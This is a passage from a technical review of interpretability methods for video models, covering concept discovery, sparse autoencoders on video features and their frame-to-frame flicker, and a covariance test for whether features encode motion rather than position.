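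Requiring segments to be connected creates the opposite problem, making it hard to capture information that is spread across the frame. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters especially for motion, because Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 spreads information about a ball's direction to tokens all over the frame.

The number of clusters also affects which concepts are found. With 12 segments per clip, the average segment in VideoMAE-B contains about 131 tokens. A ball that fills one patch throughout the clip occupies only eight tokens, so SLIC may well merge it with the background. In the second step, too few concepts could combine a container and the object in it, while too many could divide one object into several parts. VTCD chooses the number of concepts automatically by how well separated the clusters are, but these clusters need not correspond to things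 a person would distinguish. Repeating the analysis with different settings and different sets of 30 clips would show which concepts are stable. Learned dictionaries, such as those of sparse autoencoders, do not use segments and can assign several features to one token.

Finally, a person must name the concepts, usually after watching a few examples. The project page labels a concept in TCOW's layer 7 "collisions between objects", but the same examples might fit "objects close together" or "fast movement". Testing the concept on clips in which objects pass close to each other without touching could rule out some of these names.

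Starting from a named concept makes such a test easier to set up. *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (2024) collected 25 to 30 clips for each concept, trained classifiers to find each concept's direction in activation space, and measured how much that direction mattered for recognizing tennis. In the last layer, moving versions of the concepts mattered much more than still ones. This method tests a specific hypothesis but cannot find concepts that the researchers did not choose in advance.

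### Separating motion from objects and scenes

VTCD shows where a concept is, but not whether the model uses the movement or the appearance there. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) illustrates this with a baseball swing. If the player is highlighted, the model could be relying on the twist of the torso or on the jersey.

The DANCE system has separate concepts for motion, objects and scenes. It is a concept bottleneck, meaning it first scores a list of concepts and then predicts the action from those scores alone. The motion concepts are clusters of human pose sequences, an idea that *PCBEAR* (2025) had introduced for action recognition. GPT-4o lists likely objects and scenes for each action. A linear layer learns to predict these concepts from the output of a frozen video encoder, and a linear classifier predicts the action from the concept scores.

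The bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly. DANCE scored 91.1 percent on KTH, a small dataset of human actions, compared with 89.7 percent for an ordinary classifier on the same encoder. On the larger UCF-101, DANCE scored 87.5 percent and the classifier 88.4 percent. The biggest loss was 2.8 points on HAA-100, another action dataset. In a user study, more than 70 percent of responses rated DANCE's explanations as more helpful than VTCD's. This measures how clear people find the explanations, not whether they are correct.

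DANCE also differs from VTCD in that it takes its motion concepts from a pose estimator and trains a concept layer of linear probes to predict them. A probe could predict the pose sequence of a baseball swing from the appearance of a baseball field, and the explanation would still list the swing as a motion concept.

Lee and colleagues' test of DANCE on videos with altered backgrounds gives some reassurance. In videos of volleyball spiking, a relevant motion concept was still active, but the classifier gave it zero weight. Setting that weight to one corrected 98 errors and introduced one.

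Other systems describe concepts in words. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) and *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) score how well each phrase in a list matches successive short windows of a video, then classify the video from how those scores change over time. Words work better for objects than for movements. In DANCE's user study, people rated how well motion concepts matched example clips. Pose sequences scored 4.3 out of 5, while descriptions by GPT-4o scored 2.3.

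However, poses can't describe a rolling ball. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with trajectories, following individual pixels from frame to frame and clustering their paths. On Something-Something clips, 63.5 percent of the area supporting TraCE's top concepts lay within the boxes around the objects being handled, compared with 7.6 percent for DANCE. People rated DANCE's pose concepts only 2.5 out of 5 in this study, which included clips of object motion and of people interacting. The high rating in the earlier study therefore depended on the kind of clip.

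TraCE also provides stronger evidence that its predictions depend on direction. On clips whose labels specify a direction, removing the concepts that matched the correct direction reduced accuracy from 81.1 to 56.9 percent. When the same number of concepts for the opposite direction were removed instead, accuracy was 82.2 percent. When the clips played backward, the predictions matched the reversed direction 79.2 percent of the time.

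These tests show what TraCE's classifier uses, but not how the underlying VideoMAE encoder represents direction, because static features tied to particular time steps could produce the same results.

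## Training sparse autoencoders on video features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can assign a token several dictionary entries at once, such as one for a hand and one for a cup, whereas clustering puts each token in a single segment. Dokme and Vishwanath trained SAEs on video clips and found that the entries' values change more from frame to frame than the activations do. They spend much of their paper trying to fix this.

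Most of the results come from DINOv2, which processes one frame at a time. The SAE also encodes one token at a time, so no entry in a DINOv2 dictionary can be a temporal feature, even if it follows an object steadily across frames. The DINOv2 experiments show how well a dictionary tracks appearance through a clip, but not whether it captures motion.

### The TopK autoencoder

For a token x, the SAE computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂:

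z = TopK(ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c), k)

x̂ = W_d z + b

The encoder matrix Wₑ turns the token's 768 numbers into 6,144 scores. b and c are learned constants. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. TopK then keeps the k largest scores, here 64, and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space. If entry 17 has the value 2.1 in the code, the decoder adds 2.1 times column 17 to the reconstruction.

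Training minimizes

L_base = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.03 × L_aux

where L_aux revives entries that have stopped becoming active. None of the dictionaries in the main comparison contained such dead entries.

Dokme and Vishwanath trained sparse autoencoders on final-layer activations from 10,000 Something-Something v2 clips. The clips gave about 41 million tokens for DINOv2 and 16 million for VideoMAE-B. They made ten passes over the data in batches of 4,096 tokens. For training losses that compare tokens within a clip, they used batches of eight whole clips instead. They report averages over three random seeds.

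### Why the codes flicker

A small example shows how TopK can exaggerate a change. Suppose a dictionary has three entries and keeps two. In one frame the scores are (1.00, 0.95, 0.94), and in the next they are (1.00, 0.94, 0.95). The two lists are almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. After selection, the codes are (1.00, 0.95, 0) and (1.00, 0, 0.95), which share only the first entry. Their cosine similarity is

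(1.00 × 1.00) / (1.00² + 0.95²) = 1 / 1.9025 ≈ 0.53

With 64 active entries of similar size, one swap would lower the similarity only to about 0.98. But the two entries involved would change just as much, and a researcher following the one that was replaced would see it vanish while the picture barely changed.

A fixed threshold does not cause this jump. If the SAE subtracts 0.9 from every score and keeps the positive results, the codes become (0.10, 0.05, 0.04) and (0.10, 0.04, 0.05), with a similarity of 0.99. An entry near the threshold can still turn on and off, but its value is close to zero when it does.

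Dokme and Vishwanath measured flicker by the correlation between consecutive frames. The correlation averaged 0.435 for DINOv2's raw activations and 0.277 for the SAE's entries, a drop of 36 percent. It was below 0.3 for 95 percent of the entries.

They attribute the drop in correlation to TopK, which is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the selection rule, since it compares 768 values that are nearly always nonzero with 6,144 that are mostly zero. An entry may also be active only briefly because it represents something specific. For example, an entry for a fingertip should turn off at a position once the finger has moved on. Measuring the correlation of the scores just before TopK would show how much of the drop the selection causes.

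### Rewarding similar codes for neighboring tokens

The first remedy adds a contrastive loss, which makes a token's code resemble the code at the same position in the next frame more than it resembles other codes:

L_temp = −average of log [ exp(s(z_{t,p}, z_{t+1,p}) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z_{t,p}, z_{t+1,j}) / τ) ]

Here t is the frame, p the position and s the cosine similarity. The sum covers the correct match and other patches in the batch, from the same and different clips. Without those competing patches, the SAE could minimize the loss by giving every token the same code. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If the correct match has a similarity of 0.9 and a competing patch 0.5, the match's term is 55 times as large as the competing patch's at τ = 0.1 but only 2.2 times as large at τ = 0.5.

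The idea comes from language models. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) applied a similar loss to adjacent tokens of text in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, but only to the first 20 percent of the dictionary. They reasoned that a passage's topic stays the same from word to word while its grammar does not, so they left the other entries free to change. They report no loss of reconstruction quality. Dokme and Vishwanath's temporal loss compares whole codes, so it also penalizes changes in entries that represent passing details. This may be one reason why their version reduces reconstruction quality more.

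The second variant adds a spatial loss, L_spat, with the same formula but with horizontally adjacent patches of one frame as the matching pairs:

L = L_base + λ_t L_temp + λ_s L_spat

The default weights are λ_t = 0.1 and λ_s = 0.05.

The third variant lists the tokens in scan order, row by row and then frame by frame, and applies a single loss to neighbors in that list. A DINOv2 clip has 4,095 such pairs. Only 15 of them cross from one frame to the next, and they join the bottom right corner of one frame to the top left corner of the following one, so the loss never compares the same position in two frames. It still raised the correlation between frames to 0.306, slightly more than the temporal loss did (0.299). Making similar patches share entries could be enough to make the codes steadier, even without pairing the same position across frames. The comparison is not exact, though, because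 Dokme and Vishwanath chose the settings for each variant separately.

The SAE can also lower the temporal loss simply by encoding position, because the correct match is always at the same position while most competing patches are elsewhere in the frame. Entries that encode position stay active whatever happens in the video. A researcher could check for them by shifting a clip by a few patches and seeing whether the entries move with the objects or stay where they were.

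### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its dictionary so that the first part works on its own. Dokme and Vishwanath required the first 1,228 entries, 20 percent of the dictionary, to produce a rough reconstruction x̂_high without the others. They did this by adding a loss:

L_mat = 0.1 × ‖x − x̂_high‖²

The first group should then hold general content and the rest finer detail. A linear probe given only the first group identified 19.6 percent of actions correctly, about as many as probes given whole dictionaries did.

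Nesting raised the correlation between frames to 0.360 when combined with the temporal loss. But the nested versions also use a different selection rule, BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores in the whole batch instead of exactly 64 per token, so one cutoff applies to every token. In the example above, a shared cutoff of 0.9 would keep all three entries in both frames. The improvement may come from this rule instead of the nesting, and testing BatchTopK without nesting would separate the two effects.

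### The cost of steadier codes

The table shows the DINOv2 settings that Dokme and Vishwanath selected from 29 configurations. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that classifies clips into the 174 actions of Something-Something v2.

| Representation | Explained variance | Correlation between frames | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4 |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
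| Temporal loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
| Temporal and spatial losses | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2 |
| Scan-order loss | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3 |
| Temporal loss, nested | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4 |
| Temporal and spatial losses, nested | 0.310 | 0.358 | 19.7 |
| Temporal loss, nested, τ = 0.2 | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

The steadiest dictionary is more coherent than the raw activations but reproduces only 28 percent of their variance, compared with 45 percent for the standard SAE. This trade-off is doubtful for studying time, because a code steadier than the activations it describes has probably discarded some changes that the encoder represents. Ordinary explained variance would not reveal this loss, since most of a token's variance comes from what it shows rather than how it changes. A better check is to measure how well the SAE reproduces the difference between consecutive activations, xₜ₊₁ − xₜ.

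The benefit also depends on the encoder and layer. At DINOv2's layer 7, the temporal loss reduced probe accuracy from 11.3 to 2.4 percent. On VideoMAE, it made little difference at any of the three layers tested. Dokme and Vishwanath suggest that training on video had already made VideoMAE's features coherent, so they recommend contrastive losses mainly for encoders trained on still images.

Results were weaker on Kinetics-400, where cameras move more. Probe accuracy was 33.3 percent with raw DINOv2 activations, 28.3 percent with the standard SAE and 30.5 percent with the temporal version. If the camera pans by one patch per frame, the temporal loss compares a patch showing a table with one showing whatever was next to it, and there is no reason to expect their codes to match. Dokme and Vishwanath think this is the most likely reason the temporal version scores lower than the raw activations.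 They suggest using optical flow, an estimate of where each pixel moves, to find the matching patch.

However, camera motion cannot explain the whole problem, because the standard SAE lost five points without comparing any frames. The temporal loss then recovered 2.2 points, twice the 1.1 it added on Something-Something v2, so camera motion doesn't seem to make it less effective. The SAE may discard scene details that help identify actions in Kinetics-400.

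### Smoothing and softer selection

Smoothing the finished codes would be simpler than retraining the SAE. Dokme and Vishwanath tried a moving average,

z̃ₜ = α zₜ + (1 − α) z̃ₜ₋₁

and a method that reselects 64 entries from those active in the current or previous frame. They write that these methods improve coherence "by construction". But in their results the correlation only rose from 0.277 to 0.280 with α = 0.3. It fell to 0.210 with α = 0.5 and to 0.150 with reselection.

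The moving-average results are hard to explain, because a moving average should increase the correlation. In a long signal whose correlation starts at 0.277 and decays geometrically, α = 0.3 should raise the starting value to about 0.82, and α = 0.5 should raise it to about 0.68. Sequences of 16 frames give lower estimates, but the increase should still be clear.

Probe accuracy also fell from 19.1 percent to between 7.1 and 8.2 percent. This drop is surprising too if the probe receives an average over the clip, because a moving average mostly changes each frame's weight in that average. The smoothed codes may have been evaluated differently, or the implementation may contain a bug. Until someone reruns these baselines, they are poor evidence that SAEs need special training to be coherent.

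Dokme and Vishwanath also replaced TopK with sparsemax, a function that sets low scores to zero without a sudden cutoff. At the highest temperature they tried, codes had 20.2 active entries on average and the probe reached 19.8 percent. But explained variance was −0.32, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. A TopK version with the same temporal loss reached 0.309. A likely reason is that sparsemax makes every code sum to one, so the code cannot grow for tokens with larger activations.

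### What the classification scores show

All the SAEs in the table gave higher probe accuracy than the raw activations. Dokme and Vishwanath's best configuration, which is not in the table, reached 21.3 percent, an improvement of 3.9 points. Higher probe accuracy alone does not show that the SAEs found meaningful features.

Their own control experiment is evidence against this. They trained an SAE whose decoder kept its random starting values, so its dictionary consisted of random directions. The probe scored 19.6 percent on its codes and 19.7 percent on those of a normally trained SAE. Training the decoder improved reconstruction, raising explained variance on clip averages from 0.578 to 0.910. But interpretability researchers hope to name the dictionary directions, and random directions worked about as well for classification. The control is not completely random, because its encoder still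 learned when each dictionary entry should be active.

SAEs for language models have the same problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or restricted to stay near them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing specific facts.

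They also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. The recovered features were nearly all common ones. This is worrying for video, where the movement of interest may occupy a few tokens in a few clips.

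The differences between the variants are also small for a probe test set of 2,000 clips, which gives an accuracy near 20 percent a standard error of about 0.9 points. The temporal loss's advantage over the standard SAE is 1.1 points. A similar advantage with 20,000 clips (22.8 against 21.9 percent) makes this one more credible, but the ranking of the variants remains uncertain.

A similar objection applies to the retrieval results. Dokme and Vishwanath learned a linear map from video features to text vectors for the action templates, then counted how often the top result for a template was correct. For DINOv2, it was correct 4.6 percent of the time with raw activations and 13.0 percent with SAE codes. But the codes have eight times as many numbers, so the map has eight times as many weights. With the SAE's reconstructions, which have the same width as the raw activations, the figure was 5.4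 percent, so about a tenth of the gain remained at equal width. For VideoMAE, the three figures were 13.4, 25.6 and 15.2 percent, so about 15 percent of the gain remained.

The gain at equal width may show that sparse decomposition itself helps, as Dokme and Vishwanath argue, but most of the improvement requires the wider code. Expanding the raw activations to 6,144 numbers with a random nonlinear map would test whether that larger improvement requires a learned dictionary. The contrastive losses contributed almost nothing, giving 13.1 percent for DINOv2 and 25.1 percent for VideoMAE.

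Finally, they set the entries with the largest probe weights to zero without retraining the probe. For the temporal SAE, removing ten entries lowered accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 percent, while removing ten random ones had no effect. They conclude that a few entries carry much of the predictive signal. But accuracy was higher when they removed more entries, at 13.4 percent with 50 removed and 16.1 percent with 100 removed. If the first ten had held information that the others lacked, removing more could not have restored it. The probe's large positive and negative weights probably offset each other, so removing only some of them skewed its predictions. Retraining the probe after each removal would show how much information was lost.

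### Scoring features for a single meaning

Researchers hope that each SAE entry is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one kind of thing. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this by how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another:

score = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ, over all pairs of different images n and m

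Here aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m from a separate encoder. The formula printed in their paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A feature active on 1 percent of images could then score at most about 0.0001, yet they report scores above 0.9, so they must have used the weighted average described in the text.

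The score matches human judgment reasonably well. People compared the images for two features and picked the set more focused on one thing. Their choices matched the score 79 percent of the time overall, 93.5 percent when the two features' scores were far apart, and 55.7 percent when they were close.

Dokme and Vishwanath applied the score to video clips but took the similarities from the encoder under study. Features from VideoMAE, a video model, scored about 0.97, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for those from DINOv2. When they measured similarity with CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, both sets of features scored about 0.68, so VideoMAE's advantage disappeared. The problem comes from using the model's own similarities. Dokme and Vishwanath describe it as a limitation of the original method, but Pach and colleagues had used DINOv2 to score CLIP's features.

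The likely cause is that VideoMAE's clip vectors all point in nearly the same direction. If two random clips have a similarity of 0.97, a feature that activates at random also scores 0.97. The CLIP results may have the same problem. All 12 dictionaries scored between 0.668 and 0.683, which could be the typical similarity of any two clips of hands and household objects. If so, the scores wouldn't show that both encoders have equally monosemantic features, because the metric might be unable to detect a difference. Shuffling each feature's activations among the clips would give a baseline for checking this.

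Another of Dokme and Vishwanath's measures suggests that few entries represent actions. For each entry, they took the eight clips that activated it most and counted how many shared the most common action template. The lowest possible count is one, and the average across 50 top entries was 1.36 for the standard SAE and 1.74 for the scan-order version. One entry, for example, responds to flat surfaces during many different actions, which is consistent with an encoder that sees only still frames.

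### How many entries should be active

Dokme and Vishwanath took the value of 64 active entries from work on language models and didn't vary it. Measurements on image models suggest that far more are needed. Using Prisma, Joseph and colleagues found 500 or more active entries per image patch in SAEs for CLIP, while SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model, have 12 to 74 per token.

They suggest that images may contain more information per token and that methods developed for text may suit images poorly. Patch size could also matter, because this CLIP model divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens of text. If the 500 entries per token were spread over 20 times as many tokens, each token would have 25. They also found that the summary token used for classification behaves differently from ordinary patches, so one value may not suit both.

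Much of the difference may come from the training settings. An SAE without TopK usually controls the number of active entries with a penalty on their total size. For CLIP's image patches, most of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs used extremely small penalties and reproduced 99 percent of the variance. At the one layer with a substantial penalty, the SAE had only 89 active entries and explained 72 percent of the variance. This suggests that the need for several hundred entries comes from near-perfect reconstruction and is not a fixed property of images. But another of their SAEs still needed 718 entries to explain 91 percent, so vision models may turn out to need denser codes.

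Li and colleagues used this penalty on video encoders because they wanted to avoid the flicker of TopK. They minimized the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the sum of the active values, with a dictionary eight times as wide as the token. The results were much sparser:

| SAE | Active entries per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned, last layer | 40.5 | 0.59 |
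| V-JEPA 2 (large), last layer | 57.5 | 0.67 |
| TimeSformer, last layer | 12.8 | 0.90 |
| TimeSformer, second-to-last layer | 3.4 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2, last layer | about 28 | about 0.80 |
| DINOv2, last layer, TopK (Dokme and Vishwanath) | 64 | 0.45 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Both SAEs have 6,144 entries and were trained on the same dataset, but Li and colleagues' SAE explains far more variance with fewer than half as many active entries. The two teams may have scaled the activations or calculated explained variance differently. A few directions with very large values can also dominate explained variance, which may be why three or four entries are enough for TimeSformer. An SAE could then score 0.94 and still miss a subtle signal about motion.

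Testing several values of k on the encoder being studied is therefore safer than copying one from another paper. A researcher using TopK can train with 32, 64, 128 and 256 active entries and plot explained variance against k. Comparing the weakest kept score with the strongest also helps. Swaps at the cutoff barely change the code if the weakest score is tiny, but flicker will be severe if it is nearly as large as the strongest, as in the three-entry example.

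### Looking for events and changes of state

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 entries on activations from 500 runs of a vision-based robot-control model, to look for patterns linked to success and failure. Prisma can also train transcoders, which use a sparse code to predict a component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which share one dictionary across several layers or models. It supports some video encoders, but the trained dictionaries released with it are for the image models CLIP and DINO.

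A natural target for video is a feature for an event, such as a cup tipping over, but the coherence measure gives such features low scores. A perfectly accurate feature for "the cup is tipping" that is active in only one of 16 frames has a correlation of about −0.07 between consecutive frames. A feature for "the cup is lying on its side", active from the ninth frame on, scores above 0.8. The temporal loss therefore favors the second kind of feature and discourages the first. A researcher looking for the moment of change should leave at least part of the dictionary free of that loss, as Bhalla and colleagues did for text.

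An SAE can also take the activations of two consecutive time steps together, much as a crosscoder combines layers. A single entry could then represent a change between the two steps. But the SAE, rather than the video encoder, might have computed that change, as a flexible probe can. Training the same SAE on DINOv2, which encodes each frame separately, would show how many such entries the SAE can produce on its own.

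## Checking that a feature depends on more than one frame

An SAE feature that activates when a cup slides left may respond to the movement, or only to a cup at some position along its path. Because of the coupling problem, watching more example clips rarely shows which. Several quick checks help but don't rule out static explanations. Li and colleagues devised a stricter check, the No-False-Positives test, which uses clips where static features can't, on average, produce the same responses as temporal ones.

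### Shuffled and reversed frames

The simplest check is to shuffle a clip's frames or play them backward. If accuracy falls, the system as a whole uses frame order, but the classifier may be the only part that does. Unchanged accuracy is also ambiguous. Sun and colleagues (2023) found that pretraining VideoMAE on shuffled frames did not change a linear probe's accuracy, and concluded that the model makes little use of time in its pretraining task. Li and colleagues object that VideoMAE may have learned temporal features that the probe's task did not need.

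For a single feature, it is more informative to compare its value on each frame before and after the frame moves to a new place in the clip. A static feature has the same value wherever the frame appears. If the value changes, the feature depends on something besides the frame's content. That could be motion or just the frame's position in time, since VideoMAE's tokens contain information about their time step. Shuffling also makes objects jump, so a change may only be a reaction to an unnatural clip. Reversing the clip keeps movement smooth but leaves speed unchanged, so it can miss a feature that represents speed.

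Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, used shuffling to help measure whether each channel (one of the values a layer computes at every position) is static or dynamic. They made static pairs by shuffling a clip's frames, which preserves what each frame shows but destroys the motion. They made dynamic pairs by rendering a clip in two artistic styles, which preserves the motion but changes color and texture. Then they averaged each channel over the clip and correlated the averages of paired clips. A channel counted as static if the correlation was above 0.5 only for static pairs, and as dynamic if it was above 0.5 only for dynamic pairs.

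Most networks encoded mainly static information. Networks trained on Something-Something v2 encoded more dynamic information than those trained on Kinetics-400. Networks trained on Diving48, a dataset of dives that its creators designed to require attention to motion, gave results similar to those trained on Kinetics-400.

The result for C2D casts doubt on the measure, because each of this network's convolutions covers a single frame, yet it had about as much dynamic information as most networks that combine frames. Kowal and colleagues concluded that those networks capture little complex motion. But static features may also raise the dynamic score. Changing a video's style leaves outlines largely intact, so a feature for the shape of a hand would respond to both versions. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues,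 2022), an extended version of the study, acknowledges that shape is a confounder and that static and dynamic information cannot be completely separated.

The percentages for whole layers are also easy to misread because they come from a softmax over three correlations, for static, dynamic and identical pairs. The correlation for identical pairs is always 1. (The printed formula adds up the correlations of all channels, but the reported numbers only make sense as averages.) A layer with a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0 would still count as 1 / (1 + 2e), or 15.5 percent, dynamic. The 21.4 percent reported for one network trained on Kinetics-400 corresponds to an average dynamic correlation of about 0.37 and does not mean that a fifth of the channels are dynamic.

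### An image encoder as a control

The DINOv2 control works for individual tokens but not for systems with a classifier that compares frames. In *Scaling 4D Representations*, Carreira, Gokay and colleagues (2024) measured how well such a classifier can perform. They trained the same kind of small attention-based network on the outputs of several frozen encoders, adding learned position vectors to those outputs so the network could distinguish early frames from late ones even with DINOv2. The table shows results for action recognition on Something-Something v2 and for two tasks that depend more directly on motion.

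| Frozen encoder | Parameters (millions) | Action recognition (%) | Point tracking (0–100, higher is better) | Camera position error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | 303 | 52.2 | 36.6 | 2.00 |
| VideoMAE-B | 87 | 52.3 | 79.2 | 0.37 |
| VideoMAE (large) | 305 | 62.7 | 78.3 | 0.28 |
| V-JEPA (large) | 307 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

DINOv2, an image encoder, matches VideoMAE-B on actions, so a score of 52 percent does not show that an encoder has temporal features. However, video encoders of DINOv2's size score 10 to 14 points higher. On tracking and camera motion, the added network could not make up for what DINOv2 lacks, so these tasks are better evidence about the encoder, although they still don't show which of its features are temporal.

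### Clips that balance position

For the No-False-Positives test, Li and colleagues rendered 3,000 clips of a white ball moving over a plain gray background. Only the ball's position differs from frame to frame, so a static feature can depend only on that position. At each time step, they recorded the feature's activation at the token containing the ball's center, or zero if the center was off screen.

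They then compared the activation ψ with a property of the motion τ, such as speed, by computing their covariance within each clip:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (ψₜ − ψ̄)(τₜ − τ̄)

T is the number of time steps, and ψ̄ and τ̄ are averages over the clip. C is positive if the activation tends to be higher when the ball moves faster. In a single clip, a static feature can easily have a nonzero C, for example if the ball speeds up as it reaches the place where the feature is active. Over many clips these coincidences should cancel out.

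They cancel only if the ball is equally likely to be at any visible position at every time step. The starting position therefore has to be random and independent of the motion, and the starting area has to extend past each edge of the screen by at least the greatest distance the ball moves in any clip (the coverage condition). Some balls will then enter or leave the picture and some will never appear, but all of these clips stay in the set.

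A one-dimensional example shows why the off-screen starts matter. The screen has four cells, numbered 1 to 4, and a static feature is 1 when the ball is in cell 2 and 0 otherwise. The ball's speed over three steps is 0, 1 and then 2 cells per step, so a ball that starts at x is at x, then x + 1, then x + 3. The average speed is 1, so C is the last activation minus the first, divided by three.

| Start | Positions | Activations | C |
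|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | +1/3 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 0, 0 | −1/3 |
| 3 to 7 | never in cell 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If the ball starts only on screen, in cells 1 to 4, the mean covariance is −1/12. With enough clips this would be statistically significant, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the feature is temporal. The covariance is nonzero because a ball that starts on screen can be in cell 2 at the first step, when it is slow, but not at the last step, when it is fast.

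The ball moves three cells in total, so the coverage condition requires starts from −2 to 7. The covariance for the start at −1 then cancels the covariance for the start at 2, and the mean is zero. By contrast, a feature that equals the ball's speed whenever the ball is visible has a mean covariance of 4/15 over the same ten starts.

### Why static features average to zero

The proof generalizes this cancellation:

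1. The differences τₜ − τ̄ add up to zero over a clip. Subtracting ψ̄ therefore has no effect, and C is just the average of ψₜ(τₜ − τ̄).
2. Consider all clips with the same pattern of motion. They differ only in where the ball starts, so τ is the same in each of them. Their mean covariance then depends only on the feature's mean activation at each time step.
3. Because of the coverage condition, the ball is equally likely to be at any visible position at every step. A static feature depends only on that position, so its mean activation is the same number, μ, at every step.
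4. The mean covariance is μ times the average of τₜ − τ̄, which is zero.

This holds for every pattern of motion, and therefore for any mixture of them. If a feature's mean covariance differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the feature is not static.

The argument is exact only for an unlimited number of clips. Li and colleagues have 3,000, so they use a t-test and divide the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of features tested. The chance of even one false positive is then at most about 5 percent for each motion property, or 25 percent across all five, so the test's guarantee is slightly weaker than its name implies.

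Correlation cannot replace covariance here, because its average can be nonzero even for a static feature. Suppose such a feature has the value 2 in cell 0, 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere, and the ball first stays still, then moves two cells to the right. Starting positions of −2, 0 and 2 give covariances of +1, −1/2 and −1/2, which average to 0. The correlations are +1, −1 and −1, because correlation ignores how large each change is, and they average to −1/3.

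### What the test found

Li and colleagues tested speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, the size of acceleration, and direction. They generated 4,000 patterns of motion and used linear programming to choose how many clips of each to include, so that the five properties were almost uncorrelated. They tested the individual axes of each model's last layer (the 768 or 1,024 numbers in a token) and the features of SAEs, which they trained without TopK to avoid the flicker it causes.

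| Model | Axes flagged | SAE features flagged | SAE features testable on ball clips | Share of testable features flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 707 of 768 (92.1%) | 109 of 6,144 (1.77%) | 637 | 17.1% |
| VideoMAE | 540 of 768 (70.3%) | 172 of 6,144 (2.80%) | 571 | 30.1% |
| V-JEPA 2 (large) | 294 of 1,024 (28.7%) | 62 of 8,192 (0.76%) | 2,783 | 2.2% |
| TimeSformer | 426 of 768 (55.5%) | 13 of 6,144 (0.21%) | 93 | 14.0% |
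| DINOv2 | 0 of 768 | 0 of 6,144 | 597 | 0% |

The test flagged features in every video model and none in DINOv2. This is stronger evidence for temporal features than Joseph and colleagues' motion probes provide, because their clips did not balance position in this way.

The percentages for axes and SAE features are not comparable. The SAEs were trained on Something-Something v2, and most of their features are never active on a ball against a gray background. The test provides no information about these inactive features, but the total still includes them.

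Axes have the opposite problem. They are active on every clip, and a single temporal direction can affect nearly all of them. If that direction is spread evenly over 768 axes, it makes up about 0.13 percent of each one. In an experiment with artificial data, a temporal share of 0.004 percent was enough for the test to flag all 20 directions that Li and colleagues tried. If real activations behave similarly, a few temporal directions could account for the 92.1 percent, and most of what each flagged axis encodes could still be static.

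Each vector in the artificial data had 768 numbers and combined five temporal directions, 100 directions that stay constant within a clip, 50 that depend on position, and noise. The test flagged none of 200 directions without temporal content. It flagged eight of the 6,144 features in an SAE trained on these vectors. On average, 58 percent of the squared length of those eight features lay in the temporal directions, compared with 0.3 percent for the other features.

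This check confirms that the test can detect small temporal signals. It doesn't test the coverage condition, because Li and colleagues gave the position-dependent parts a random sign in every clip, which makes their covariance average to zero wherever the ball starts. The DINOv2 result is better evidence that the balancing works, since its features respond to position.

### Acceleration or step number?

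In every video model except the fine-tuned VideoMAE, the test flagged far more axes for acceleration than for any other property. For the pretrained VideoMAE, it flagged 515 axes for acceleration and six for speed. Fine-tuning on Something-Something v2 raised the number for speed to 352 and left the number for acceleration about the same, at 496. Li and colleagues cannot explain why the test flagged so many axes for acceleration. The test is probably not more sensitive to acceleration, because it generally responded most weakly to that property in the artificial data.

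The step number could be part of the answer. The proof covers only features that depend on the ball's position alone. A feature for "a ball at step 3" also depends on the step. The model can compute this feature without comparing frames, but the test can still flag it if the average acceleration across all the clips is higher at some steps than at others.

The linear program balances the five properties against each other but not against the step number, so a property's average can differ from step to step. The tests with DINOv2 and the artificial vectors cannot reveal this problem because DINOv2 never receives the step number and the vectors did not include it. The researchers could remove the problem by requiring the linear program to choose patterns of motion for which each property has the same average at every step.

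### Erasing the flagged features

Li and colleagues tested whether the models use their temporal features by erasing those features and measuring accuracy on 1,740 clips from Something-Something v2, ten for each class. They replaced every token x with x − Px, where P is the projection onto the space spanned by the features' decoder directions. This leaves everything outside that space unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

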